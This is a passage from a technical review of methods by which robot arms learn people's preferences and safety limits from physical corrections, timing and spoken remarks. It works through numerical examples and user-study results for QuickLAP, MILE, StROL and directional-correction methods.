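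That last result is to be expected, because the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing without helping it learn what the person meant. If someone pushes the robot away from her body and it learns nothing from the push, it goes back to its old path when she lets go, just as it would under plain impedance control. Bobu and colleagues suggest that this is acceptable for a robot that assists someone and receives occasional corrections, but that a robot that shares a task with a person should stop and ask what they meant.

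The method can also assign high confidence to a wrong explanation. Bobu and colleagues applied the same idea to full demonstrations, where the robot has time to estimate weights and confidence together. Twelve people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. From one starting position, the robot correctly assigned low confidence to every explanation. From another, some people's paths also happened to stay clear of a laptop, and the robot assigned high confidence to the explanation that they were avoiding it. More varied demonstrations lowered that confidence. A larger hypothesis space makes this problem worse because it is more likely to contain some wrong reward that fits.

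The opposite error occurred with the table. The robot's feature added up the distance from the table at every point on the path, so the best-scoring demonstration would lower the cup to the tabletop at once and slide it along. Most people lowered it gradually. The robot interpreted a single gradual demonstration as a poor attempt, although all twelve demonstrations together led it to the right weights. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing feature from a person who doesn't behave as the probability model predicts.

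Someone also has to collect example pushes for each feature and use them to set the width of the bell curve N. If the curve is much too wide or much too narrow, c approaches 1 and the robot learns from everything again. Bobu and colleagues had no automatic way to set the width.

### Teaching the missing feature

A robot with low confidence could instead ask the person to teach it the feature it lacks. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) proposed doing this with "feature traces" in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*. To teach a robot about closeness to a laptop, the person places the arm directly above the laptop, where the feature is highest, and leads it away until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this in other directions and from other heights.

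The robot assumes that the feature falls steadily along each trace. It trains a small neural network to give a higher value to the earlier of any two positions on a trace, using the Bradley-Terry formula with feature values in place of rewards. A trace with 31 recorded positions therefore provides 465 comparisons. The robot also trains the network to give all the starting points similar values, and likewise all the end points. It then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and updates that weight from the push it could not explain.

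An alternative is to ask for full demonstrations and train a network on the whole reward. Bobu and colleagues compared the two approaches on a real robot arm that had two features and lacked a third. When experts taught the robot, feature traces gave a more accurate reward at every amount of data tested, even though the demonstrations contained more recorded positions. Part of the reason is that a trace starts over the laptop, while good demonstrations never pass over it and so contain little direct evidence of how bad that would be.

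Some features are more work for the person to teach than others. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a longer version of the study, reports that four traces were enough to teach distance from the table or from a laptop. A feature that discouraged passing between two objects needed more, and the network still learned only its general shape. The experts also had to choose whether to give the network positions or orientations, because it learned badly from both together. So a designer still has to anticipate something about what people will want to teach.

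Twelve people new to the method, all with technical backgrounds, also tried it. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. They gave ten traces for each of three features, and the results were much closer to the experts' than to those of an untrained network. Several said they knew what they wanted to show but found the interface frustrating. When the robot lacked one feature and learned it from these novices, its reward was still more accurate than one learned from expert demonstrations. When every feature came from novices, the advantage was no longer reliable. The comparison put the novices at a disadvantage because the demonstrations came from experts who had handled the real arm. It also favored them in one way, since the robot learned how to weigh the new features from corrections and demonstrations supplied by experts.

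Giving ten traces is a lot of work for someone who only wanted to nudge the arm. The robot may also ask to be taught a feature it already has, because a clumsy push can lower its confidence too. The experimenters told participants which features to teach, so the study does not show whether people can identify the feature behind their own push. Some wishes, such as comfort, may be too abstract to trace. Traces also suit limits poorly, because a feature that jumps at a boundary doesn't fall steadily along a path.

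### Learning from people who push badly

Even when the robot has all the right features, people push too hard or slightly in the wrong direction. Losey and O'Malley's Kalman filter allows for this with a setting for how noisy corrections are. In the simplest case, with a single weight, the filter multiplies the feature difference by P / (P + N), where P is the uncertainty of the current estimate and N is the expected noise. If P and N are both 1, the multiplier is 1/2. If N is 4 instead, the multiplier is 1/5, and the robot needs more pushes before it changes its behaviour much. Another setting accounts for changes in the person's wishes from one correction to the next, since people may not know exactly what they want.

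Averaging over pushes in this way works well for random slips but less well for a person who always pushes too hard, because averaging does not cancel a consistent error. The noise setting is also the same for deliberate and irrelevant pushes, whereas the robot estimates β for each push.

Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, deal with consistent errors by changing the learning rule itself. Their example is an arm that should keep a cup away from a pitcher. A person who overcorrects makes the robot swing between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it, and it may never settle. To find out when this happens, Mehta and colleagues treat the estimated weights as a moving object that should come to rest at the true weights. If e is the remaining error and s is the step the rule takes after a push, the estimate gets closer to the truth when

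$$\lVert s \rVert^2 < 2\, e \cdot s$$

A step improves the estimate only if it points roughly towards the true weights and does not overshoot too far. Suppose there is one weight, with a true value of 1 and an estimate of 0.8. Any step between 0 and 0.4 brings the estimate closer to the true value. A step of 0.3 overshoots to 1.1 but is still closer than before, while a step of 0.5 takes the estimate to 1.3, which is farther away.

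Nobody can check this condition while the robot is in use, because it depends on the true weights, so Mehta and colleagues check it beforehand in simulation. They draw possible true weights from a prior, which describes what people are likely to want, and simulate a person whose pushes have random errors and a consistent bias. They then train a neural network to add a correction to the ordinary step so that the condition holds for as many of these pushes as possible. In their laptop example, a robot using the original rule could take one push to mean that it should ignore the laptop and a similar push to mean that it should avoid it. With the correction, the robot draws the same conclusion from similar pushes.

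In simulations and a user study, the modified rule estimated people's wishes more accurately and with less regret than existing methods for learning during a task. Its weakness is that the designer has to supply the prior and the simulated person. Mehta and colleagues found that the rule still outperformed the alternatives with an accurate prior and an inaccurate simulated person, or with no prior and an accurate simulated person. They do not claim that it works when both are inaccurate. A prior also favours common wishes, so people with unusual wishes may find the robot harder to teach. And because the network only corrects weights on features the robot already has, it doesn't help when a feature is missing.

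All of these methods concern how people push. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) looks at when they push, and questions earlier work's assumptions that people step in only once the robot has strayed far enough from the goal and that they can judge whether a correction is necessary. That work does not consider that the robot's own behaviour may change how readily people intervene. If a person steps in too early, the robot receives a correction it did not need. If they trust it too much and leave a mistake alone, a robot that treats the lack of a push as approval will learn that the mistake was right.

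## Using the order and timing of corrections and the words that go with them

The methods described so far learn from each push separately. They don't use earlier pushes, how long the person watched before stepping in, or what the person said at the time, all of which can help a robot work out what the person meant by a push.

### Pushes that make sense only together

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot holding a full bag of groceries between its two arms. The robot is moving the bag to a wet part of the table on the right. The person wants it on the left but can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the right arm to the left squeezes the bag, so the person then pushes the left arm to the left too, to restore the bag's shape.

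A robot that learns from each push separately infers from the first one that squeezing the bag is fine. It could instead wait and learn from the final path, but by then the groceries are already on the table. The final path can also mislead the robot, because someone who corrects one arm at a time may never get the whole path right.

Li and colleagues let each push bend the path that the previous push left behind. After K pushes, this gives a series of trajectories from ξ₁ to ξ_K. They score the whole series with an auxiliary reward, which they call accumulated evidence:

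$$D(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \delta^{K-i} R(\xi_i) - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert u_i \rVert^2$$

R is the usual weighted sum of features, calculated with the candidate weights θ, and u_i is the i-th push. The discount δ makes earlier trajectories count for less than the latest one. They still count because people care about what happens along the way. For example, people wouldn't crush the groceries to save themselves a push. The last term subtracts the person's effort.

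The score alone does not show which weights the person has in mind, since some weights give almost any series a high score. Li and colleagues therefore compare it with D*, the best score that any K pushes could have earned under the same weights:

$$P(\text{pushes} \mid \theta) \approx e^{D(\theta) - D^*(\theta)}$$

This comparison accounts for the squeeze. If nobody can move the bag to the left without briefly squeezing it, then even the best possible series of pushes for someone who cares about the bag includes a squeeze.

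Suppose the robot is choosing between two sets of weights. Under the first, the person wants the bag on the left and in good shape, and their two pushes score 0.1 less than the best possible pair. Under the second, only the destination matters, so restoring the bag's shape was wasted effort and the pushes score 1.5 less than the best pair. The formula gives 0.90 for the first set and 0.22 for the second. If the robot considered both sets equally likely at first, the probability that the person cares about the bag's shape rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

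Finding D* is slow because a computer has to work out both when to push and how hard. Li and colleagues compute it before the task for a set of candidate weights and store the results. During the task the robot can learn after every push, but it can only choose among those candidates, whereas the update rule can move a weight to any value.

Nine people tested the method by pushing two real robot arms that held a grocery bag, five times each. Li and colleagues told them which of three sets of weights to convey. The robot identified the right set 82 per cent of the time when it learned from the whole series of pushes, 53 per cent when it learned from the final path and 31 per cent when it treated the pushes separately. The last result was no better than guessing, which would have been right a third of the time. In some cases, treating the pushes separately led the robot towards the right weights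 at first and then away from them as more pushes came in.

Another 15 people corrected simulated robots in a web browser. With one robot, the final path was about as informative as the whole series of corrections, but with two robots it was much less informative. The order of pushes therefore seems to matter mainly when a person cannot fix everything at once. Someone correcting a single arm that carries a mug can often fix the whole path, and in that case the main advantage of learning from the series is that the robot doesn't have to wait until the end to learn.

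### The decision to step in

Anyone who pushes an arm at a particular moment has also chosen not to push it earlier. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, built a model of this choice. Their robot learns a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation, instead of reward weights, and people take over with a game controller instead of pushing. But the model would apply equally to pushes. A person has to decide whether to step in before seeing what the robot does next, so they compare what they would do themselves with what they expect from the robot:

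$$P(\text{step in}) = F\big(V_{\text{person}} - V_{\text{robot}} - c\big)$$

V_person is the value of the person's own action, V_robot is the value of the action the person expects from the robot, and c is the effort of intervening. F is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability and gives one half at zero.

In an example from Korkmaz and Bıyık, a robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. Suppose the person's action would be worth 3 more than the robot's if the jar is glass, but only 0.5 more if it is plastic. With c at 1, the person steps in with a probability of 98 per cent for the glass jar and 31 per cent for the plastic one. If nobody steps in, that is good evidence that the robot was not about to do anything very bad, but little evidence that its action was the best one.

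The robot can learn without being given these values. If people choose actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. Korkmaz and Bıyık can therefore train two neural networks directly on the record of when people took over and what they did. One network learns the policy and the other learns what people expect the robot to do.

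In one test, a real robot arm had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. With this method, its success rate reached 80 per cent after four rounds of three runs each, while competing methods hardly improved. In a study with ten people, the model also predicted interventions better than a neural network trained only to classify them.

Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge two weaknesses in the model. It assumes that people accurately predict what the robot will do, and it accounts for only the current situation, whereas people often wait to see whether a robot recovers. *Q-OIL* (2026) provides evidence that this waiting matters. In real takeovers, the robot's latest action was about as good as at times when nobody intervened. The takeovers differed in that the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps.

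### What the timing reveals about the goal

Wang and colleagues tested whether the timing of a correction helps a robot infer where the person wants it to go. Their data came from the user study in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, in which 120 people each supervised a seven-joint arm as it put blocks into coloured holes, 64 times in an hour. The arm sometimes aimed slightly off target or at the wrong hole, and people could take hold of it and move it whenever they liked. They believed it was learning from them and that each success would increase their pay. In fact, the experimenters had fixed its motions in advance and paid everyone the full bonus. The study produced 3,585 corrections.

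Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict when someone would step in, using seven measures of the robot arm's motion up to that point, such as how steadily it moved and how well it matched the smooth path a person might expect. The network predicted interventions better than one given only the path's efficiency, which represents the usual assumption that people correct a robot because its path is not the best one. For most groups of corrections, leaving out the distance to the goal improved the predictions. People may pay more attention to how the arm is moving than to how far it still has to go.

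The robot infers a goal from the timing by calculating, for each possible goal, how probable a correction at that moment would be if that goal were correct. For example, an arm might pass over a blue hole and continue towards a red one. If the person grabs the arm just after it passes the blue hole, the timing fits the blue hole much better than the red one.

Wang and colleagues found that combining the timing of corrections with where people grasped the arm and which way they first moved it gave the robot a better estimate of the goal than either kind of information alone, as long as they left out corrections from the last tenth of the path. By that stage people often grasped the arm close to the goal, so the gripper's position was already enough to estimate it. Timing can help a robot guess the goal sooner, but in a task this simple it does not improve the guess made after people let go,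 because they usually release the gripper very near the goal.

According to Wang and colleagues, people in the original study tended to step in earlier, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent. A model of timing trained on one robot may therefore mispredict when people will correct a more or less competent one.

### Turning one correction into many comparisons

Wang and Fitzgerald use the same data to learn a value function, which scores the robot's state at each moment. They train it on pairs of states in which one should score higher than the other. They derive these pairs from what people did when they corrected the arm, rather than by asking people to choose between trajectories.

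Wang and Fitzgerald take pairs of states from the motion before and after the intervention. They match the corrected path to the rest of the planned path at 30 points and assume that the corrected state is better at each one. They also assume that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in, so each state before the intervention was better than the next. If the arm moved for five seconds before the intervention and the robot recorded its state ten times a second, this gives 49 pairs of neighbouring states. With the 30 pairs from afterwards, one correction provides 79 comparisons.

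One alternative they tried was to compare the average score of the corrected path with that of the planned path. Another assumed that the robot's behaviour improved up to a peak and then got worse. A third compared every earlier state with every later one, which would give 1,225 pairs in the same five seconds, but comparing only neighbouring states usually worked better. An intervention seems to be better evidence that the robot's behaviour was getting worse at each step than it is for a complete ranking of everything the robot had done.

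Wang and Fitzgerald could not check the value function directly because a person's true values are hidden. Instead, they tested whether it helped to find the goal and to predict when the person would step in. They used 876 corrections, only about a quarter of those in the original study. All came from before the last tenth of the path, so that there was enough motion before and after each correction to compare.

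To find the goal, the robot measures the features relative to each possible goal in turn and looks for the one that makes the comparisons fit best. The result is a probability for every square centimetre of an area 40 by 60 centimetres. Wang and Fitzgerald measured its divergence from a narrow distribution centred on the true goal, where zero means a perfect match:

| Comparisons used for training | Weighted sum of features | Neural network |
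|---|---|---|
| Corrected over planned, at 30 points | 1.574 | 0.073 |
| Corrected over planned, path averages | 1.704 | 0.703 |
| Each state over the next | 2.095 | 0.159 |
| Rise to a peak, then decline | 2.570 | 0.239 |

A divergence of 1.574 means that places near the goal typically received about a fifth of the probability they should have had. With a divergence of 0.073, they received about 93 per cent of it. One likely reason for the gap is that a weighted sum gives each feature the same importance throughout the task. Heading straight for the hole may matter a lot at the end of the path and very little at the start, and a neural network can represent this. The features here describe motion in general, so the result does not show that a weighted sum would do as badly with features chosen for the task, such as height above a table.

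Wang and Fitzgerald also had to supply the true goal for every correction in the training data, because they trained the neural network to make the comparisons fit best at that goal. A robot in a kitchen would not have this information.

The robot used the scores from the last ten seconds to predict how long it would be before the person intervened. In the runs that Wang and Fitzgerald used to choose their settings, the average error was 0.94 seconds with comparisons from before the intervention and 1.12 to 1.18 seconds with comparisons from after it. Shuffling the order of the scores made the predictions worse for five of the six methods, including the one trained to prefer each state over the next, so those predictions depended on how the scores changed over time. The test was easier than real use because the robot knew the true goal and every path in the data ended in a correction, so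 it never had to predict whether the person would intervene.

The comparisons from after the intervention were best for finding the goal, and those from before it were best for predicting the intervention. Wang and Fitzgerald therefore trained a separate value function on each set and used both together. The combination did well on both tests, but it was not significantly better than the best single value function on either.

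They then repeated the tests on people whose corrections the robot had not seen in training, and the combined method did not do significantly worse on either test. This is encouraging, but everyone in the study had the same goal, to put a block in the matching hole. A harder test would include people who disagree about how close a mug may come to a laptop.

Wang and Fitzgerald also built a version of MILE that learns value functions instead of policies. The combined method was significantly more accurate than this version on both tests, and the MILE version became significantly worse at finding the goal with new people. This is only indirect evidence about MILE itself, which Korkmaz and Bıyık designed to improve a robot's behaviour. Wang and Fitzgerald did not use their learned values to control a robot, so nobody yet knows whether doing so would reduce the number of corrections needed.

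### Combining a push with a remark

People often say why they are pushing the robot. QuickLAP, which Abi Nader and colleagues built on the original update rule, uses a language model to interpret these remarks. The model receives the person's words, the robot's current weights and how much the push changed each feature. It first marks the features that the remark is about, then suggests a weight change, μ, for each feature, with a confidence, m, between 0 and 1.

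QuickLAP treats μ as a noisy measurement of the difference between the weight the person has in mind and the robot's current weight. The higher the confidence, the less noise it assumes. It combines this measurement with the evidence from the push by Bayes' rule. For a feature that the remark is about, the result is a weighted average:

$$\text{change in weight} = w\,\alpha\,\Delta\Phi + (1 - w)\,\mu$$

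$$w = \frac{v}{v + \alpha}, \qquad v = k^2 \left(\frac{1-m}{m}\right)^2$$

The first term contains αΔΦ, the change that the ordinary rule would make after the push alone. The variance v represents the noise in the remark, and k sets its scale. The robot follows the push when the confidence is close to 0, which makes w close to 1, and follows the remark when the confidence is close to 1. If the remark is not about a feature, QuickLAP assumes beforehand that that feature's weight is almost certainly right, so the weight hardly changes.

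Suppose a robot arm carries a mug between a laptop and a person sitting beside it, and someone pushes the arm up and away from both. Distance from the laptop and distance from the person each increase by 0.3. Both weights start at 0, the learning rate α is 0.5 and k is 1. The push is ambiguous between the two features, and the one-at-a-time rule cannot resolve the ambiguity because both features changed equally.

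| What the person says | Confidence | Suggested change | New laptop weight | New person weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| "Careful!" | 0.2 for both | 0.2 for both | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| "Keep it away from the laptop" | 0.8 for the laptop | 0.6 for the laptop | 0.55 | 0 |

With the vague remark, w is 0.97 and the robot learns almost exactly what it would have from the push alone. The specific remark largely determines the new weight for the laptop, where w is 0.11, and keeps the robot from learning anything about the person. In practice, QuickLAP limits the suggested change to five times the change in the feature, so a remark about something the push did not affect has no effect.

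Giving a confident remark a high weight is also risky, because a language model can assign high confidence to a misreading. At a confidence of 0.8, the push in this example would be too weak to correct the error. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the confidence figures are reasonably accurate and say that this assumption needs more testing.

In driving simulations by Abi Nader and colleagues, a simulated person steered a car away from a traffic cone and made remarks of varying clarity. The average error in the learned weights was 0.51 with steering alone. When the robot used the remark only to decide which weights to change, the error fell to between 0.37 and 0.39. The full method reduced it to 0.17 for "Steer clear of the cone" and to 0.28 for "Be careful." Even the vague remark helped, because the language model also received information about which features the steering had changed.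 Without that information, it could not reliably interpret vague remarks.

Abi Nader and colleagues also tested a version in which the language model used the push but the update itself did not. In simulation, this version was about as accurate as the full method. It also did about as well in a pilot study in which 12 expert users corrected a simulated arm with a 3D mouse. Both versions did better in that study than learning from the physical input alone.

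The results were different for the 15 people who drove the simulated car, who had no such expertise. The error was 0.58 with steering alone, 0.57 with the remark alone and 0.46 with both, a significant improvement over either alone. Participants also ranked the combined method significantly higher. Many used phrases such as "move to the right lane," which did not correspond to any of the robot's features, and the steering then provided the missing information. One person told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. Another said "coin" instead of "cone," but the system still identified the cone because there was no coin in the scene.

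These studies support combining the two kinds of feedback, but nobody in them touched a robot. Someone turning a steering wheel has far fewer ways to change the wrong feature than someone pushing an arm with seven joints. Speech also added a delay of about three to six seconds for recording the remark, transcribing it and running the language model twice, although Abi Nader and colleagues expect to get this below one second. With the current delay, an arm that needs 15 seconds to carry a cup would cover a good part of its path before the remark changed anything.

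QuickLAP also needs a list of features in advance. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) proposes using people's words to change that list. Its language models add missing features, broaden those that are too specific and hide those that don't matter. The robot then learns the weights from full demonstrations, which require more from the person than a push and a remark.

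## Learning a limit from the direction of corrections

A robot that has learned a weight for something people dislike will accept more of it if it gains enough in return. Suppose the penalty for a trajectory is its duration in seconds plus 0.1 for every newton of contact force, the force the robot applies to a person or an object. Pressing with 40 newtons instead of 10 adds 3 to the penalty, so the robot presses harder whenever doing so saves more than 3 seconds. With a limit of 15 newtons, the robot never presses with 40, however much time that would save.

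### Why a limit is not a large weight

A larger weight only increases the penalty for force. At a weight of 1 per newton, the robot still increases its force from 10 newtons to 40 if this saves more than 30 seconds. The larger weight also slows the robot down where nobody minds the force. It takes up to 5 extra seconds to press with 5 newtons instead of 10, although both are well below the limit.

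For some tasks, no weight leads to the same behaviour as the limit. Suppose the robot has three trajectories to choose from:

| Trajectory | Duration | Contact force | Cost at 0.1 per newton | Cost at 0.2 per newton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 s | 40 N | 14 | 18 |
| Middle | 14 s | 15 N | 15.5 | 17 |
| Gentle | 15 s | 5 N | 15.5 | 16 |

With a limit of 15 newtons, the robot chooses the middle trajectory, the fastest one allowed. No weight would make it choose the middle trajectory, which scores better than the fast one only if the weight is above 0.16, and better than the gentle one only if the weight is below 0.1. As the weight rises, the robot switches straight from the fast trajectory to the gentle one.

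Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same thing for a problem with a continuous range of options, where every weight leads either to a solution that breaks the limit or to one that is needlessly far inside it. They note that some weight does give the same solution as the limit when the problem is convex, meaning that a weighted average of two solutions never scores worse than the same weighted average of their scores. But designers rarely know that weight in advance. Planning a path around an obstacle is usually not convex, because the average of a path to the left and a path to the right goes through the obstacle.

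Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take several training runs. In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and it took seven runs to find a weight that achieved this without zeroing too many. They also object that weights make concessions hard to see. Raising a force limit from 15 newtons to 20 plainly relaxes a safety requirement, but lowering the weight on force, which also relaxes it, seems only to tune the robot. They don't object to using weights for soft preferences.

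If a designer can measure what people accept, such as how much contact force is comfortable, the robot can use the measured limit. But it is hard to specify in advance how far a moving arm may tilt a pot of water, or how close a robot may come to a particular person. The robot could learn these limits from people's corrections.

### Using only the direction of a push

The method for learning limits from corrections grew out of one for learning weights. In the update rule from Bajcsy and colleagues, a stronger push bends the trajectory more and so changes the weights more. Jin, Murphey and colleagues argue in *Learning From Human Directional Corrections* (2022) that this makes a robot harder to correct as it gets closer to what the person wants.

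Suppose a mug is 2 centimetres too high, and being too low is as bad as being too high. Lowering it by 3 centimetres is an improvement, but lowering it by 5 is not. When the mug is only 1 centimetre too high, even lowering it by 3 makes things worse. As long as the mug is too high, though, any downward push has the right direction. Jin and colleagues therefore use directional corrections, in which the robot uses only the direction of a push. Half of all possible directions count as valid, and this share does not shrink as the robot improves.

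In a simulated pendulum task, the older rule became unstable near the end of learning with one strength of correction and learned slowly with corrections about two thirds as strong. The new method worked well at both strengths. It keeps a region of possible weights and, after each correction, removes those for which the correction would have been a step in the wrong direction.

Seventeen people then tried both methods in two simulated games, steering an arm around an obstacle and a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) through a gate:

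| | Direction only | Direction and strength |
|---|---|---|
| Arm: successful rounds | 98% | 80% |
| Arm: corrections per successful round | 3.66 | 11.21 |
| Quadrotor: successful rounds | 94% | 82% |
| Quadrotor: corrections per successful round | 3.27 | 12.20 |

All four differences were statistically significant. But participants corrected the robots with a keyboard, where holding a key down longer made the correction stronger. People who can feel an arm resist may judge strength better. The two methods also differed in how they updated the weights, so the study does not isolate the effect of ignoring strength.

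The robots in these games avoided the obstacles without learning where the obstacles were. Jin and colleagues gave the arm features such as its joint angles and their squares, and people's corrections changed the weights on those features until the best path happened to miss the obstacle. With a different target, the same weights could send the arm into it. A robot that had learned the boundary could plan around it on the way to any target.

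### Cutting down the possible limits

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, adapted the approach to learn such a boundary. "MPC" stands for model predictive control, in which the robot plans a short stretch ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. The designer supplies the task cost J, which might be the time or energy the robot uses, and the robot learns only the limit. It allows a trajectory ξ if

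$$g_\theta(\xi) = \phi_0(\xi) + \theta_1 \phi_1(\xi) + \dots + \theta_r \phi_r(\xi) \le 0$$

This is again a weighted sum of features, but the coefficients θ now determine where the boundary lies rather than how much the robot gives up to stay away from it. The first feature has no coefficient because multiplying the whole sum by a positive number would not move the boundary.

To keep inside the boundary, the robot plans the trajectory with the lowest value of

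$$B(\xi, \theta) = J(\xi) - \gamma \ln\big(-g_\theta(\xi)\big)$$

The second term is a barrier. For a limit of 15 newtons, g could be the force divided by 15, minus 1. With γ at 1, the barrier adds 1.1 to the cost at 10 newtons, 2.7 at 14 and 7.3 at 14.99. It grows without bound as the force approaches 15, so no saving in time can outweigh it. A smaller γ lets the robot get closer to the limit.

Xie and colleagues make two assumptions about people's corrections. One is that a correction, on average, points in a direction that lowers B for the limit the person has in mind. Close to the limit, where the barrier is steep, this means that people push towards safety. Farther away, they may also push to help the task along. The other assumption is that people step in before the robot's plan crosses their limit. In symbols,

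$$\langle \bar{a}, -\nabla B(\xi, \theta_H) \rangle \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad g_{\theta_H}(\xi) < 0$$

where ā is the average correction, θ_H holds the coefficients of the person's limit and ∇B is the direction in which B rises fastest. The angle brackets denote a product that is positive when two directions roughly agree. Pushing ten times as hard multiplies this product by ten but does not change its sign, so strength has no effect.

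Suppose a robot has to learn from a person's pushes how high it may carry a mug. This height is the only unknown limit, and the task favours carrying the mug high. The robot's estimate of the limit is 0.60 metres, and because of the barrier it carries the mug at 0.50 metres. The person then pushes the mug down.

If the limit is 0.60 metres, the advantage of going higher exactly balances the barrier when the mug is at 0.50 metres. If the limit were higher, the barrier would be weaker at that height and raising the mug would be an improvement, so the downward push rules out every limit above 0.60 metres. The second assumption rules out every limit below 0.50 metres, because the person would have corrected the robot earlier. After one push, only limits between 0.50 and 0.60 metres remain.

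With more coefficients, the hypothesis space has more dimensions, and each correction makes two flat cuts through it. The cut from the direction of the push always passes through the robot's current guess, because the plan is the best one for that guess. If the guess is near the edge of the space, the cut could remove only a sliver. The robot should therefore guess near the middle, so that the cut removes a good part of the space whichever way the person pushes. Finding the exact centre of mass takes too much computation when there are many coefficients. Xie and colleagues instead fit the largest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) they can inside the remaining space and use its centre as the next guess.

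### Corrections that come too late

The method relies heavily on the assumption that people step in before the robot crosses their limit. Suppose the person in the mug example wants the mug no higher than 0.30 metres, but only notices when it is already at 0.50. The robot still uses the push to rule out every limit below 0.50, including the true one. Since it never restores a limit it has ruled out, no later push can lead it to the right answer.

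Xie and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that correcting a car after it has crashed is useless. That is a good argument for collisions, but a robot can cross many other limits without immediate damage, for example by holding a mug too high for several seconds. People may not know their limit until the robot has crossed it. They may also wait to see whether the robot recovers, as the takeovers in *Q-OIL* suggest.

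The method has two safeguards. A person can trigger an emergency stop and restart the robot from a safe position, in which case the robot rules out no limits. In two of their experiments, Xie and colleagues also started the robot with a very strict limit, so that a drone at first would not approach a gate at all. A strict start helps because people's first corrections then loosen the limit. If the robot guesses a limit of 0.20 metres, carries the mug at 0.15 and is pushed upward, it rules out limits below 0.20. The robot also assumes that the mug is still within bounds, which is true in this case.

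A person may also push the robot for a reason that has nothing to do with a limit. The robot will still learn a limit from the push, because the designer has fixed the task cost and the limit is the only thing the robot can change. If someone pushes the mug down because they prefer it lower, the robot will learn a limit that keeps it from lifting the mug over a box, even if the person would have allowed that. The method therefore suits tasks in which the designer already knows the trade-offs and the robot only has to learn the limit.

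### How many corrections it should take

Because each cut removes a minimum share of the hypothesis space, Xie and colleagues can calculate how many corrections the robot needs at most. With r coefficients, a cut removes at least 1/r of the volume. Valid corrections never cut away the coefficients that match what the person wants. If these fill a ball of radius ρ, the robot must find one of them before the remaining space becomes smaller than the ball. This gives a bound of

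$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\big(\tau_r \rho^r / V_0\big)}{\ln(1 - 1/r)} \right\rceil$$

corrections, where V₀ is the volume at the start, τ_r is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in r dimensions, and the brackets mean rounding up.

The first test of this method used a simulated pendulum that has to swing upright without breaking a limit on a combination of its angle and speed. The combination has two coefficients, with true values of 0.6 and 1, and the robot starts out knowing only that both lie between −6 and 2. The hypothesis space is therefore a square with sides of 8 and an area of 64. The robot succeeds when its guess is within 0.02 of the true values, which is a circle with an area of π × 0.02², or about 0.00126. Each correction removes at least half of the remaining area. After 15 corrections, as much as 0.00195 could remain, which is more than the area of the circle. After 16, at most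 0.00098 remains, which is less, so the bound is 16 corrections.

The article gives 17.28 instead because it omits the factor π from the circle's area. The error does not affect the formula.

In 50 simulated runs, the robot needed 11.76 corrections on average. For comparison, Xie and colleagues adapted a method they call gradient matching, which needed 240.38. Gradient matching treats each push, including its strength, as an exact measurement of the direction and steepness of the best improvement.

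Much of this large difference may come from the settings. The comparison method used an optimiser with a learning rate of 0.02, which typically moves each coefficient by at most about 0.02 per correction. If it started from the middle of the square, as the cutting method did, one coefficient had to move from −2 to 1, which alone would take about 150 corrections. The best of its 50 runs needed more than 160. A higher learning rate might have narrowed the gap considerably. The simulated person also followed the cutting method's assumptions exactly.

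Choosing the centre of the ellipsoid made little difference to the average number of corrections. When the robot instead guessed at random from the remaining space, it needed 11.88 corrections on average, although the number varied more between runs and the computation took about 25 per cent longer. The centre matters mainly for the guarantee, since a random guess can land near an edge of the space.

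A harder test used a simulated two-joint arm in a narrow, winding corridor. The limit had five coefficients, and the robot learned it in 25 to 30 corrections. With the ranges and accuracy that Xie and colleagues chose, the formula gives a bound of 69 corrections.

### When the true limit is outside the range

The same reasoning lets the robot detect some cases of misspecification. If the true coefficients lie outside the starting range, each correction pushes the guess towards the edge nearest to them, and the remaining space shrinks to nothing at that edge. The robot can therefore report a problem if its last guess is very close to an edge. Xie and colleagues tested this by restricting both pendulum coefficients to values between −1 and 0.8, although one of the true values was 1. The guess moved towards the edge, and learning stopped after the seventh correction.

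This is more than most methods offer, but it covers only one kind of misspecification. The proof assumes that some set of coefficients describes the person's limit but lies outside the range. If the robot has no feature for what the person cares about, the problem Bobu and colleagues studied, no such coefficients exist and the proof does not apply. A few pushes in the wrong direction could also drive the guess to an edge even when the range includes the right coefficients.

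### Fifteen people teach a robot

Xie and colleagues then recruited 15 people at Arizona State University for two simulated games and a task with a real robot arm. In one game, participants taught a drone to fly through a narrow gate. A trial counted as a success only if the drone got through six times in a row. In the other, they taught an arm to pass its gripper through a slot. A trial failed if it took more than 25 corrections or the participant gave up. Each person played each game ten times.

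For the real task, a Franka arm carried a watering pot past a sink and had to pour water into the sink on the way. The arm went slack when participants touched it, and they moved it by hand. The robot used the direction the gripper moved as the correction. Each person had five trials, with up to 15 corrections per trial.

| Task | Corrections given by | Successful trials | Corrections per successful trial |
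|---|---|---|---|
| Drone through a gate | Keyboard | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Simulated arm through a slot | Keyboard | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Real arm pouring water | Hand | 84.0% | 6.88 |

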